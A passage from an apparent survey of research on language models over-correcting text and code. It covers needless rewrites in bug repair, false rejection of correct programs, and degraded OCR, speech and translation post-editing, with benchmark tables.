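But prompts that imply a fault can't be the only cause of false rejections. A neutral request to explain why a program did or didn't meet its requirement more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and sharply raised Llama's, though it lowered Mistral's. Even when the prompt asked only for a verdict and implied nothing about the answer, models rejected between a quarter and more than half of the correct programs.

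Giving a model the option to leave text alone is not enough to prevent over-correction. The full prompt let a model answer yes and stop without offering a fix. Karpo and Chernodub's bare prompt for English essays told models to copy any sentence without errors, but most of the models still over-corrected. The first request in Chang and Zhu's method asks which errors a sentence contains and doesn't list "none" as an option. Needless changes still fell, perhaps because the last request asked for few changes and allowed the model to return the sentence as it was.

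A broader explanation, which Jin and Chen mention, is that the model takes the prompt as a cue for how strict to be. Someone who asks for reasons and repairs sounds like a demanding reviewer, even if the request allows for a program with no faults. This would explain why false rejections rose as false acceptances fell, though it doesn't explain why Mistral became more lenient when it had to give reasons.

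None of these studies varies the order of the verdict and the reasoning independently of the request for a fix. Varying each separately, on paired correct and faulty programs, would show which matters more. Until then, a cautious design would have the model analyze the text or program and then decide whether it needs a change. It would ask for the change only in a separate request, so that the prospect of making a fix can't influence the decision.

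## Repairing programs when the smallest fix is known

Jin and Chen's models often rejected programs that worked. A model can also over-correct a faulty program by changing far more than the fault requires. This is easy to measure with planted bugs, because the smallest fix is known.

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests, and damaged each one in one or two places. For example, they changed "less than" to "less than or equal to", moved the end of a loop by one, or reversed a sort. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. The known repair changes a single token in half of them and never touches more than two lines.

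One of the functions had an off-by-one error. Changing one line fixes it, and the corrected function passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

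They measured whether each repair passes the tests, its excess edit distance, and its added cognitive complexity, which is how much more branching and nesting it contains than the known repair. Three experienced developers then compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Among the decided cases, the repair that most of the developers found easier to review had the smaller excess edit distance in 95% and the smaller added complexity in 73%.

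A large edit can also be a valid alternative fix. To check, an annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% of the repairs contained unnecessary changes (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%), so the measure mostly captures over-editing. The audit relied on one person's judgment and covered only large edits, so it provides little evidence about moderate ones.

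### The effect of one clause

The basic request ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The only change in the other version was the added phrase "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table shows some of the models with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each cell gives the share of functions repaired, then the average excess of the successful repairs.

| Model | Basic request | With the added clause |
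|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8%, 0.070 | 93.2%, 0.056 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0%, 0.097 | 88.2%, 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0%, 0.129 | 88.0%, 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8%, 0.299 | 83.5%, 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0%, 0.327 | 78.2%, 0.285 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8%, 0.397 | 76.5%, 0.270 |

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 27%. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. Excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the repair rate rose in 40.

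Asking models for restraint helped them fix more bugs, whereas in English essays it made them miss more errors. One likely reason is that every function contained a bug and the prompt asked what was wrong, so the models were unlikely to leave the code unchanged. Each needless change could also break something.

The word "complete" in the basic request may have encouraged some of the rewriting. The function had no missing part, so a model could reasonably take the word as an invitation to add input checks. Both versions of the request contain it, so the comparison is fair, but a plain request to fix one bug might have produced smaller edits from the start.

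Including a clause mattered more than its wording. With Qwen3-14B, asking for the smallest possible patch cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.035, and a three-line budget cut it to 0.024. The repair rate with the budget was 79%, about the same as without any clause. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave the highest repair rate, 81%, with an excess of 0.050.

The models that repaired the most functions also tended to change the least. With the basic request, all ten combinations that repaired at least 87% of the functions had an excess below 0.12, and all seven that repaired fewer than 75% had an excess above 0.26. These results don't fit a simple pattern of better models over-editing more. They also don't show that greater ability makes models edit less, because broad rewrites may have caused some of the failures and the models differ in many ways besides ability.

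### What the models added

Zhu and colleagues categorized 530 passing repairs from five models. These were the most extreme cases, with an excess of at least 0.5, and made up about 6% of all the passing repairs in that part of the study. One repair could fall into several categories.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and broader input handling | 64% | Accepting JSON and lists when the bug was one wrong check on numeric data |
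| Solving the task again in a different way | 63% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changing what the function returns or does | 35% | Writing processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| New features | 24% | Adding a legend, a grid and summary lines to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

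The third kind is probably the most dangerous. If another program expects one record per line, it will fail when it receives a JSON array, even though the repaired function passes its own tests.

GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 repairs, 213 of which it had written itself. Without those 213, the share with extra checks falls to 53% and the share that solve the task again rises to 70%. These are still the two most common kinds.

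Difficulty doesn't explain where the large edits occurred. Models repaired 87% of the functions with a wrong slice boundary, where the code took one item too many or too few from a list. That was the highest repair rate among the bug types most associated with over-editing, but those repairs also had the largest excess, 0.353. Zhu and colleagues think such bugs are ambiguous, because a boundary that is off by one can look like a sign of careless input handling throughout the function.

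### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off, using only the functions it repaired in both settings. With the basic request, reasoning slightly lowered the excess for most of the models shown, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the preservation clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller and simpler repairs when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 made larger and more complex ones.

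The full results suggest that reasoning can amplify the model's interpretation of the task. GPT-5.4's average excess was higher with reasoning than without it under the basic request (0.39 against 0.33), but lower when the prompt included the clause (0.23 against 0.29). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. These averages cover somewhat different sets of functions, so this is only weak evidence.

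Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of model size using the Qwen2.5-Coder series, which runs from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally repaired more functions, but their successful repairs did not become steadily smaller. With the basic request, excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

A second comparison left the visible tests out of the prompts and included two sizes of model from each of two families. The cells again give the share of functions repaired and the average excess.

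| Model | Basic request | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 80.3%, 0.135 | 85.3%, 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 78.2%, 0.155 | 82.0%, 0.101 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 81.2%, 0.159 | 84.8%, 0.112 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 77.2%, 0.220 | 83.0%, 0.138 |

In both families, the smaller model repaired more functions and changed less code. The clause almost eliminated the difference in excess between the two Qwen2.5-Coder models and cut the difference between the Qwen3-Coder models by more than half. Unlike in the essay tests, the larger models didn't overtake the smaller ones. The gaps in repair rate are only 2 to 4 points on 400 functions, so they could be due to chance, and two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

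Comparisons with very small models are harder to interpret. Scoring only successful repairs denies a model credit for leaving a bug in place, but it also means that each model's average covers different functions. Suppose a tiny model repairs 40 of the 400 functions with an average excess of 0.05, and a large one repairs 320 with an average of 0.12. The tiny model's average may be lower only because the 40 functions it repaired had the most obvious bugs. The large model might have changed just as little in those 40, but its average also includes 280 functions that the tiny model got wrong, and the tiny model's edits to those aren't scored. A fair comparison would use only the functions that both models repaired. The problem matters much less at 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the repair rates are close.

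### Counting the lines that needed changing

Excess edit distance treats a valid alternative fix as too large. Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, partly avoid this problem by testing each part of a repair. Their programs contain one to four planted bugs, each on a single line. For each bug, they take a version with all the other bugs fixed, insert the model's changes near that bug, and run the tests. If the program passes, the model gets credit for fixing the bug, even if its code differs from the known repair.

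Recall is the share of bugs fixed in this way. Precision is the share of the changed lines that were needed. If a model changes ten lines in a program with two bugs, and two of those lines fix both bugs, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. The scoring allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix needs them.

All nine models had instructions to make minimal edits. These are five of them, with scores in percent:

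| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

GPT-5.1-Codex scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but about 60% of the lines it changed did not need changing, compared with 28% for Claude. The absolute figures make all the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 examples that at least seven of the nine models handled perfectly.

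Reasoning helped models produce programs that passed the tests, but it did not reduce unnecessary edits. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate rose from 71% to 79% of programs, while its precision fell from 48% to 45%. The two versions of Kimi K2 differed in the same way, but they were trained separately.

When Chai and colleagues removed the request for minimal edits, precision dropped for every model they tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%. So Gemini's precision in the table depended largely on the instruction to make minimal edits.

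With up to three further attempts, models passed more tests and fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. This was also true when they could see the tests and error messages. An error message shows that something is still wrong, but not that the model has already changed too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise system with this kind of feedback, and only about half of the lines it changed were necessary.

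Newer models did better on a harder set with bugs spanning several lines, some of them in files from real projects. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 78% precision. Gemini's repairs passed the tests on 85% of the programs, while GPT-5.5's passed on 84% with a precision of 61%, so a model evidently doesn't have to rewrite freely to repair programs well.

### Bugs that people made

Planted bugs are smaller and tidier than most real ones. *Large Language Models for Programming* (Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu, 2026) uses faulty programs that seven people submitted to the contest site Codeforces, each paired with the same person's later correction. A model's score is the amount of the faulty program it preserved divided by the amount the person preserved, so a score of 1 means that the model kept as much as the person did.

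The table covers 115 faulty programs where the person's own correction left at least 90% of the code unchanged. The basic prompt already included an instruction to change as few lines as possible. A program that automatically refines prompts then produced a stricter version with more rules.

| Model | Basic prompt: preserved, solved | Stricter prompt: preserved, solved | Solved from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
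| GPT-5-nano | 0.64, 73% | 0.61, 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72, 89% | 0.76, 83% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.83, 95% | 0.93, 90% | 93% |

When the prompt asked for careful editing, OpenAI's stronger models preserved more of the original code, the reverse of inverse scaling. This isn't a clean test of size, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes and GPT-5.1 belongs to a later release than the other two.

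With the stricter prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 preserved more code but solved fewer problems, whereas the preservation clause improved both results. This may be because the clause was added to a request that didn't ask for restraint, while the stricter prompt added pressure to one that already included the warning "The more lines you change, the more points you lose." Past some point, more pressure probably makes a model leave out changes that the program needs.

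The last column may help explain why a model would rewrite a program instead of repairing it. GPT-5-nano solved 90% of these problems when it wrote a new program and 73% when it had to repair an almost correct one. Starting again can be easier for a weaker model. Some of these problems were probably in the models' training data, which would make writing a new solution easier still.

Over-repair can also introduce new faults that tests miss. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, studied 200 regression bugs, in which a change to a program breaks something that used to work. They examined 59 of GPT-4o's failed repairs and classed 12% as over-repair and 44% as misdiagnosis.

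In one over-repair, a program decoding messages from a device needed only a check that at least two bytes remained before it read a status code. GPT-4o added six checks. One of them could make the program skip reading the device's time without moving past the bytes that held it. The program would then read part of the time as the status and record a wrong position. The patch passed every test because none used an incomplete message.

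GPT-4o correctly repaired 39 of the 200 bugs when the prompt described the change that had caused the bug, and 24 when it didn't. In one case, GPT-4o fixed the bug with either prompt, but without the description it also altered similar-looking, unrelated code. Telling a model what went wrong may therefore prevent unnecessary edits better than a general warning to change little, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

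### When a larger patch contains useful work

A coding agent that works on a whole project can change many files, and its patches are usually longer than a developer's. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compares 28 systems that repair real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in open-source projects. All of them made more changes than the developers did, and the median system made 122% more. Systems that told the model to keep patches minimal made 209% more changes than the developers on average, and systems without that instruction made 191% more. The systems also differ in design, so these figures don't show how the instruction would affect any one of them.

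Length alone is a poor measure of over-editing for such patches. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. If the program still passed, they counted the block as unnecessary.

On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of those problems, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 89% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86% in a developer's. The developers' figure is lower partly because people also write code for purposes that the tests don't check. Goel and colleagues then also compared how the programs behaved with and without each block, using the developer's patch as a guide.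 This method naturally favors the developers, who came out 4.5 points ahead.

Of the unneeded blocks of code that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs close to the ones tested. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, so most of it was not left over from debugging. When asked to review their own patches, they found 36% of the unneeded code, and about two thirds of what they flagged was unneeded.

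Stronger models did not consistently leave more unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of needed code had almost no relation to how many problems a model solved. The only three models that did significantly worse than developers were versions of Gemini Flash, Google's cheaper line. But on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Some of that may be a selection effect, like the one with very small models, because a model that solves more tasks is also judged on harder ones.

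### Fixing the same program again and again

In all these tests, the program was faulty or the task required a change. Wang-Lin and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps "fixing" a program that may already be correct. The model sees only the current version, with no test results and no record of its earlier changes. This could happen when a user accepts every suggestion without checking, or when several agents pass code to one another.

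Two fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were given 40 C++ programs submitted for each of 20 contest problems, some correct and some faulty. In one version of the test, the model rewrote the whole program at each step. In the other, it named the most important bug, if any, and replaced only the passage containing it. Both models could leave a program unchanged.

Let α be the repair rate and β the damage rate at each step. If a fraction f of the programs is faulty, one step repairs a fraction αf of all the programs and breaks a fraction β(1 − f). The step repairs more programs than it breaks only if f is greater than β / (α + β), the threshold given in the last column of the table. The repair rates come from runs that began with faulty programs, and the damage rates from runs that began with correct ones. All runs used the model's most likely output.

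| Model and kind of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate | Share that must be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 2.3% | 29.3% | 93% |
| Gemini, whole program | 10.1% | 16.5% | 62% |
| Qwen, one passage | 0.4% | 42.4% | 99% |
| Qwen, whole program | 1.9% | 9.9% | 84% |

The thresholds are rough because the rates are averages over every step in a run. But even the best of the four combinations would do harm on average unless most of the programs were faulty. Larger models with access to tests would probably do much better, but Wang-Lin and colleagues didn't evaluate any such models.

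Replacing one passage did more damage than rewriting the whole program. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a whole rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas changing one passage may require a compensating change elsewhere. They also suspect that a model often favors one correct solution. It can write that solution when it rewrites everything, but when it can change only one passage, it alters a working program to be more like that solution and breaks it. Limiting the size of each edit therefore doesn't prevent over-correction if the model wrongly identifies a bug.

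Many runs never settled on one version of the program. In one run, Gemini changed a length calculation from l − k + 1 to l − k, treating the original as an error. At the next step, it treated l − k as an error and changed it back. Because it always chose its most likely output and had no record of the earlier version, it would keep switching between the two forever. Its explanation for the first change said that the length should be l − k + 1, the expression it was removing.

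These cycles were longer and much more common when the model changed one passage at a time. Some alternated between correct and faulty versions, so whether the user ended up with a working program depended on when the process stopped. Other runs ended because the model tried to replace text that wasn't in the program, or reported a bug and then replaced the passage with an identical one.

### Turning down the model's suspicion

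Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for an internal signal in Qwen associated with finding bugs. They asked it whether each program contained a bug, allowing only Y or N as an answer. They put programs in one group if Qwen gave Y a probability above 90%, and in another if it gave N a probability above 90%.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

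v = average activations for "buggy" programs − average activations for "bug-free" programs

The result is a direction in activation space. A program's score is how far its activations lie along this direction, which indicates how strongly the model represents the program as buggy. Around layer 19, this score separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Two checks suggest that the direction reflects more than the model preparing to write Y or N. In layers 19 to 22, it was no more similar to the difference between those two answers than a random direction would be. Pushing the activations along it also changed how many problems the model reported in a separate task, which asked for counts of logical errors, formatting issues and so on.

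To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the direction to its activations while it worked:

steered activations = original activations + γv

A positive γ makes the model more suspicious, and a negative one makes it less so. With γ = 0.5, Qwen made slightly more rounds of changes, but runs often ended early because it tried to replace code that did not exist. With γ = −0.5, it stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact and repaired none of the faulty ones.

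Steering prevented few repairs in this experiment because Qwen repaired very few programs anyway when it worked on one passage at a time. It would prevent many more in a model that is good at finding bugs. In a demonstration with slightly stronger steering, Qwen classified the text in a program that printed "Hello, Word!" as correct, although it had detected the missing letter without steering.

Suppressing the direction stopped useful repairs along with harmful ones because of how the direction was found. Wang-Lin and colleagues grouped the programs by whether Qwen judged them faulty, not by whether they passed their tests. The direction therefore tracks Qwen's judgment, right or wrong, and suppressing it makes Qwen edit less often without making it better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

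## Correcting scanned text, speech transcripts and translations

The models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested broke more programs than they repaired unless most of the programs were already faulty. Something similar happens when models correct scanned text, speech transcripts and machine translations. The quality of such text ranges from nearly perfect to barely readable, so it shows how the value of editing depends on the input. The unedited text also serves as a baseline, and an editor that scores below it has done more harm than good.

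### Scanned historical pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Libraries processed millions of old newspaper pages with software far worse than today's, and processing them all again is impractical. A cheaper option is to have a language model correct the existing text without seeing the image, using context to infer what was printed.

Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, compared systems for doing this on English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century. Their error rate is roughly the share of characters that are wrong, missing or extra. For three of the eight tests, they took pages from old German books and degraded some of the images before running the OCR software, which gave them similar text at three levels of noise:

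| Images | Error rate, untouched | Error rate, best system | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 0.40% | 0.29% | 28% |
| Slightly degraded | 2.40% | 0.54% | 78% |
| More degraded | 5.46% | 0.82% | 85% |

On the cleanest pages, only one character in 250 was wrong, so an editor could fix few errors but introduce many. Replacing one correct seven-letter word can cancel out seven one-letter repairs. Ehrmann and colleagues found that over-correction was a recurring problem on such pages.

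A team from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI had the best results on all eight tests, although a second team effectively tied with it on one. The winning team used a 24-billion-parameter model further trained on historical documents and examples of the task. After each correction, the system checked for invented text, missing text and over-correction, and reran the model if it found any. This lowered the share of suspicious corrections from 42% to 6%, so even a model with this training needed its corrections checked.

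An entry that used Qwen3-8B without further training shows that an average can hide how much damage a model does. It lowered the error rate in English from 2.15% to 1.76%, but raised it slightly in French, from 1.76% to 1.85%, even though it improved many more French passages than it made worse. It must have severely damaged a few passages or done most of its damage in long ones. Someone who spot-checked a few of the French passages would probably have approved the result.

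These scores also miss some over-correction. The competition was mainly about making archives searchable, so the scoring software ignored capital letters and punctuation. An editor could have modernized the punctuation of every newspaper without lowering its score, a change that would matter to a historian who studies how people wrote.

### Telling over-correction from chatter

A correction step can also make a good transcript much worse. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, extracted text from Spanish publications about the Visigoths in five ways, and then had Qwen3-8B correct each result. The table gives the share of characters that were right:

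| Extraction method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 98.7% | 82.8% |
| Docling with Tesseract | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| PyMuPDF | 84.1% | 56.0% |
| Docling without OCR | 83.4% | 77.1% |

All five got worse. The last two methods read text already stored in the file, so their averages leave out documents that had none.

The model was instructed not to rewrite anything and to return only the corrected text. It still over-corrected, changing the correct Latin word *possessores* to the more familiar Spanish *poseedores*. It also sometimes returned an explanation instead of a correction.

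On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7%, which would require errors amounting to nearly half the text. Long explanations or missing passages are a more likely cause of most of the loss than changes to individual words. There were only three documents of each type, so a complete failure on one could also explain much of the drop.

Correction didn't always help when the input was poor, either. On pages with several columns, it raised the share of correct words from 69.5% to 72.3% for Docling with EasyOCR, but lowered it from 54.5% to 18.3% for PyMuPDF. Switching to a better extraction program helped far more, since Marker's uncorrected text was more accurate than any of the corrected versions.

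Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, measured the effect of explanations directly. When they tested models on 18th-century English books, Meta's Llama models typically wrote "Here is the corrected text", then the correction, then a list of changes. The researchers aligned each output with the original OCR text and removed anything before or after the matching part.

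This matters because the scoring software counts every extra character as an error. Suppose a 1,000-character page has 70 wrong characters, and a model fixes 30 of them but adds a 300-character list of its changes. The software counts the 40 remaining wrong characters plus the 300 in the list, for a total of 340 errors.

The table shows how much each model reduced the character error rate. A minus sign means that the rate went up.

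| Model | Whole output | Chatter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | −74.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −57.4% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −53.6% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 28.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 58.1% |

With the chatter removed, the largest Llama model beats both Gemma models. The first column, which includes the chatter, makes the Llama model appear to ruin the text and a Gemma model an eighth of its size appear to be a much better editor. A simple program can remove chatter, but needless changes inside the text are much harder to find and undo.

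Spelling conventions also affected the scores. Old books in English use a long *s* that looks like an *f*, and GPT-4o replaced it with the modern letter. Kanerva and colleagues did not count this as an error. If they had, GPT-4o's improvement would have been 34.9% instead of 58.1%. In Finnish newspapers, where the main difference was an old *w* for the modern *v*, an 11.9% improvement would have become a 10.1% deterioration. Whether GPT-4o over-corrected the Finnish text therefore depends on whether the user wants the letters exactly as printed.

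### Larger models and cleaner text

Once the chatter is removed from the models' output, the results are evidence against a small-model advantage. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model removed about twice as many errors as the 8-billion-parameter one, and the larger Gemma model also did better than the smaller one.

The larger models were also better at using extra context. When Kanerva and colleagues included the preceding passage in the prompt, the two largest open models improved, while the three smaller ones got worse and sometimes left out part of the text.

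Every open model raised the error rate in the Finnish text, although that text had more errors to fix than the English. None of those models officially supports Finnish, and an editor has to be competent in a language to correct it. Even in Finnish, the larger model in each family raised the error rate less than the smaller one.

More recent models can improve fairly clean text too. In a study from July 2026, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, transcribed 94 snippets from Swiss newspapers by hand and used them to test models on the output of five OCR programs. These are character error rates in percent, with the noisiest output first:

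| OCR program | Untouched | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88 | 7.63 | 3.41 | 4.13 |
| Tesseract | 9.34 | 9.09 | 6.34 | 6.48 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 4.63 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 2.23 |
| Apple Vision | 3.66 | 4.80 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Google Document AI | 2.90 | 3.42 | 1.75 | 1.53 |

Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o, an older commercial model, improved the three noisier outputs and made the two cleanest ones worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max improved all five. So editing may do harm below a certain level of noise, but that level is lower for a better editor.

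Qwen3 32B lowered the *word* error rate on all five outputs, so Konstantinidis and colleagues are too harsh on it when they say that smaller models like it often degrade the text because they add material of their own and don't follow the instructions. On Google's output, the word error rate fell from 12.5% to 9.7%, but the character error rate rose.

Word errors can fall while character errors rise, because an OCR error usually affects one character and therefore one word, whereas an added word counts as one wrong word but several wrong characters. If a model fixes three words with one wrong character each and adds one six-letter word, the text has two fewer word errors but about four more character errors. The edited version would probably be better for people searching the archive, but it might not be for a scholar quoting from it.

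The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Qwen3.7 Max is from a later generation than Qwen3 32B, and Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved all five outputs too.

### Speech transcripts with several candidates

A speech recognition program ranks many possible transcripts, and researchers often give the editor the top five instead of only the best one. The words these candidates share are probably right, and the differences between them show where the recognition was uncertain and give some idea of what the words sounded like. This gives the editor part of the information that the error model provides in the noisy-channel formula, so it relies less on what people usually say.

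Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, used this method for West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. One speaker said "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken" ("there were only about twenty people"). All five candidates had the last three words right but the opening wrong, with versions such as "de wine mat" and "de wiene moat". GPT-5.1 restored the correct opening, although no candidate contained *der* or *mar*.

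On a public set of recordings, 13.5% of the words in the top-ranked transcripts were wrong. The table shows what happened when Qwen3-8B edited them with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt:

| Worked examples | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 14.4% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Giving Qwen3-8B three examples removed two thirds of the harm, and more examples didn't help. No number of examples made its corrections better than leaving the transcripts alone. GPT-5.1 also did best with three examples, but its error rate was 8.9%, lower than the 9.6% that would result from always picking the best of the five candidates.

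Hao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to choosing one of the candidates. This prevented most over-correction, but also most of the useful corrections. Under this restriction, GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 12.1%. It improved 14% of the sentences, left 84% unchanged, and made very few worse. When it was free to write its own version, it improved 35% of the sentences but also damaged more of them.

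GPT-5.1 may have seen some of the public sentences during training, since many come from Wikipedia. To rule this out, the researchers recorded people reading sentences written for the study and text from a storybook with no electronic edition. GPT-5.1 lowered the error rate on these recordings from 21.1% to 13.8%, while Qwen3-8B lowered it only to 20.8%. GPT-5.1 improved 55% of the transcripts and made 7.5% worse.

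A score close to the baseline can mean that an editor is changing almost nothing. After further training on Frisian transcripts, Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 13.4% on the public recordings, compared with 13.5% for the unedited transcripts, but it had returned 97% of the sentences unchanged. GPT-5.1 made many more changes, and about 81% of them were right.

Children's speech provides a cleaner comparison of sizes. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations*, trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to correct transcripts of conversations between children and clinicians. The prompt told the models to use only words found in the candidates. If an output was more than three words longer than the best candidate, the researchers discarded it and kept the candidate. These are word error rates in percent:

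| Source of the transcripts | Untouched | 1 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, small version | 46.7 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| Whisper, large turbo version | 40.8 | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| Same, after training on such conversations | 32.1 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| WavLM, after training on such conversations | 66.3 | 56.8 | 50.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one in every row, but in the third row the best choice was to leave the transcripts alone.

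The amount of noise doesn't fully explain that row. In a second set of recordings, of children talking to a virtual tutor, the turbo version of Whisper got 20% of the words wrong without special training, and the 8-billion-parameter model lowered that to 18%. So editing helped a transcript with 20% errors and slightly harmed one with 32%.

The kind of error seems to matter as well. WavLM spells out words letter by letter and makes spelling mistakes that an editor can see. Whisper works more like a language model, so its mistakes are more often real words, which are harder to detect from the text alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that another language model can add little in that case, especially since it can't hear the recording.

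### Deciding when to edit a translation

Editing a machine translation is different because the model also receives the original text, so it can check the meaning. But an accurate translation may still not be what the client wants. Professional editors correct mistakes and adjust the style at the same time, and a model has to decide which sentences need correcting or restyling.

*LangMark* (2025) is a collection of more than 200,000 short passages of marketing text. A system built for the client translated them from English into seven languages, and professional linguists then corrected the translations. In the main test, models from 2024 edited the translations with 20 related examples in the prompt. Scores from 0 to 100 measure overlap with the linguists' versions, and the unedited translations average 81.1 across the seven languages.

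| Company | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 81.2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 79.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 81.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 78.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 79.8 | GPT-4o: 81.9 |

The cheaper Google and Anthropic models beat the stronger ones in all seven languages, which is the best evidence for a small-model advantage among these tasks. However, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini in all seven.

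How cautiously the models edited explains their ranking better than their size does. The linguists had also changed most of the passages that GPT-4o changed, but GPT-4o left alone many others that they had corrected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more of the passages that needed work, but also many that didn't. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the fewest edits of any model and scored close to the baseline because it changed so little.

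As with learner essays, the scores probably exaggerate the harm done by the models that edited more, because a valid fix can lose points for its wording. All the models made fewer edits in total than the linguists did, so even those that edited the most weren't rewriting everything.

The examples in the prompt may have been a poor guide to how often a model should leave a translation alone, because each one showed an English passage and its finished translation but not the machine's first attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with no examples, averaging 79.1 instead of 78.4.

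*Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, September 2026) found two opposite ways to fail at this decision. The study tested models on translations of English literature into Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, and measured how many word edits per 100 words were still needed to reach the professional version.

After training on professional corrections, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters copied 71.5% of a sample of 200 sentences unchanged, and only 4% of its outputs matched the professional's version. Over the whole test, it raised the number of edits needed from 25.0 to 25.9. The 4-billion-parameter version raised it to 25.4.

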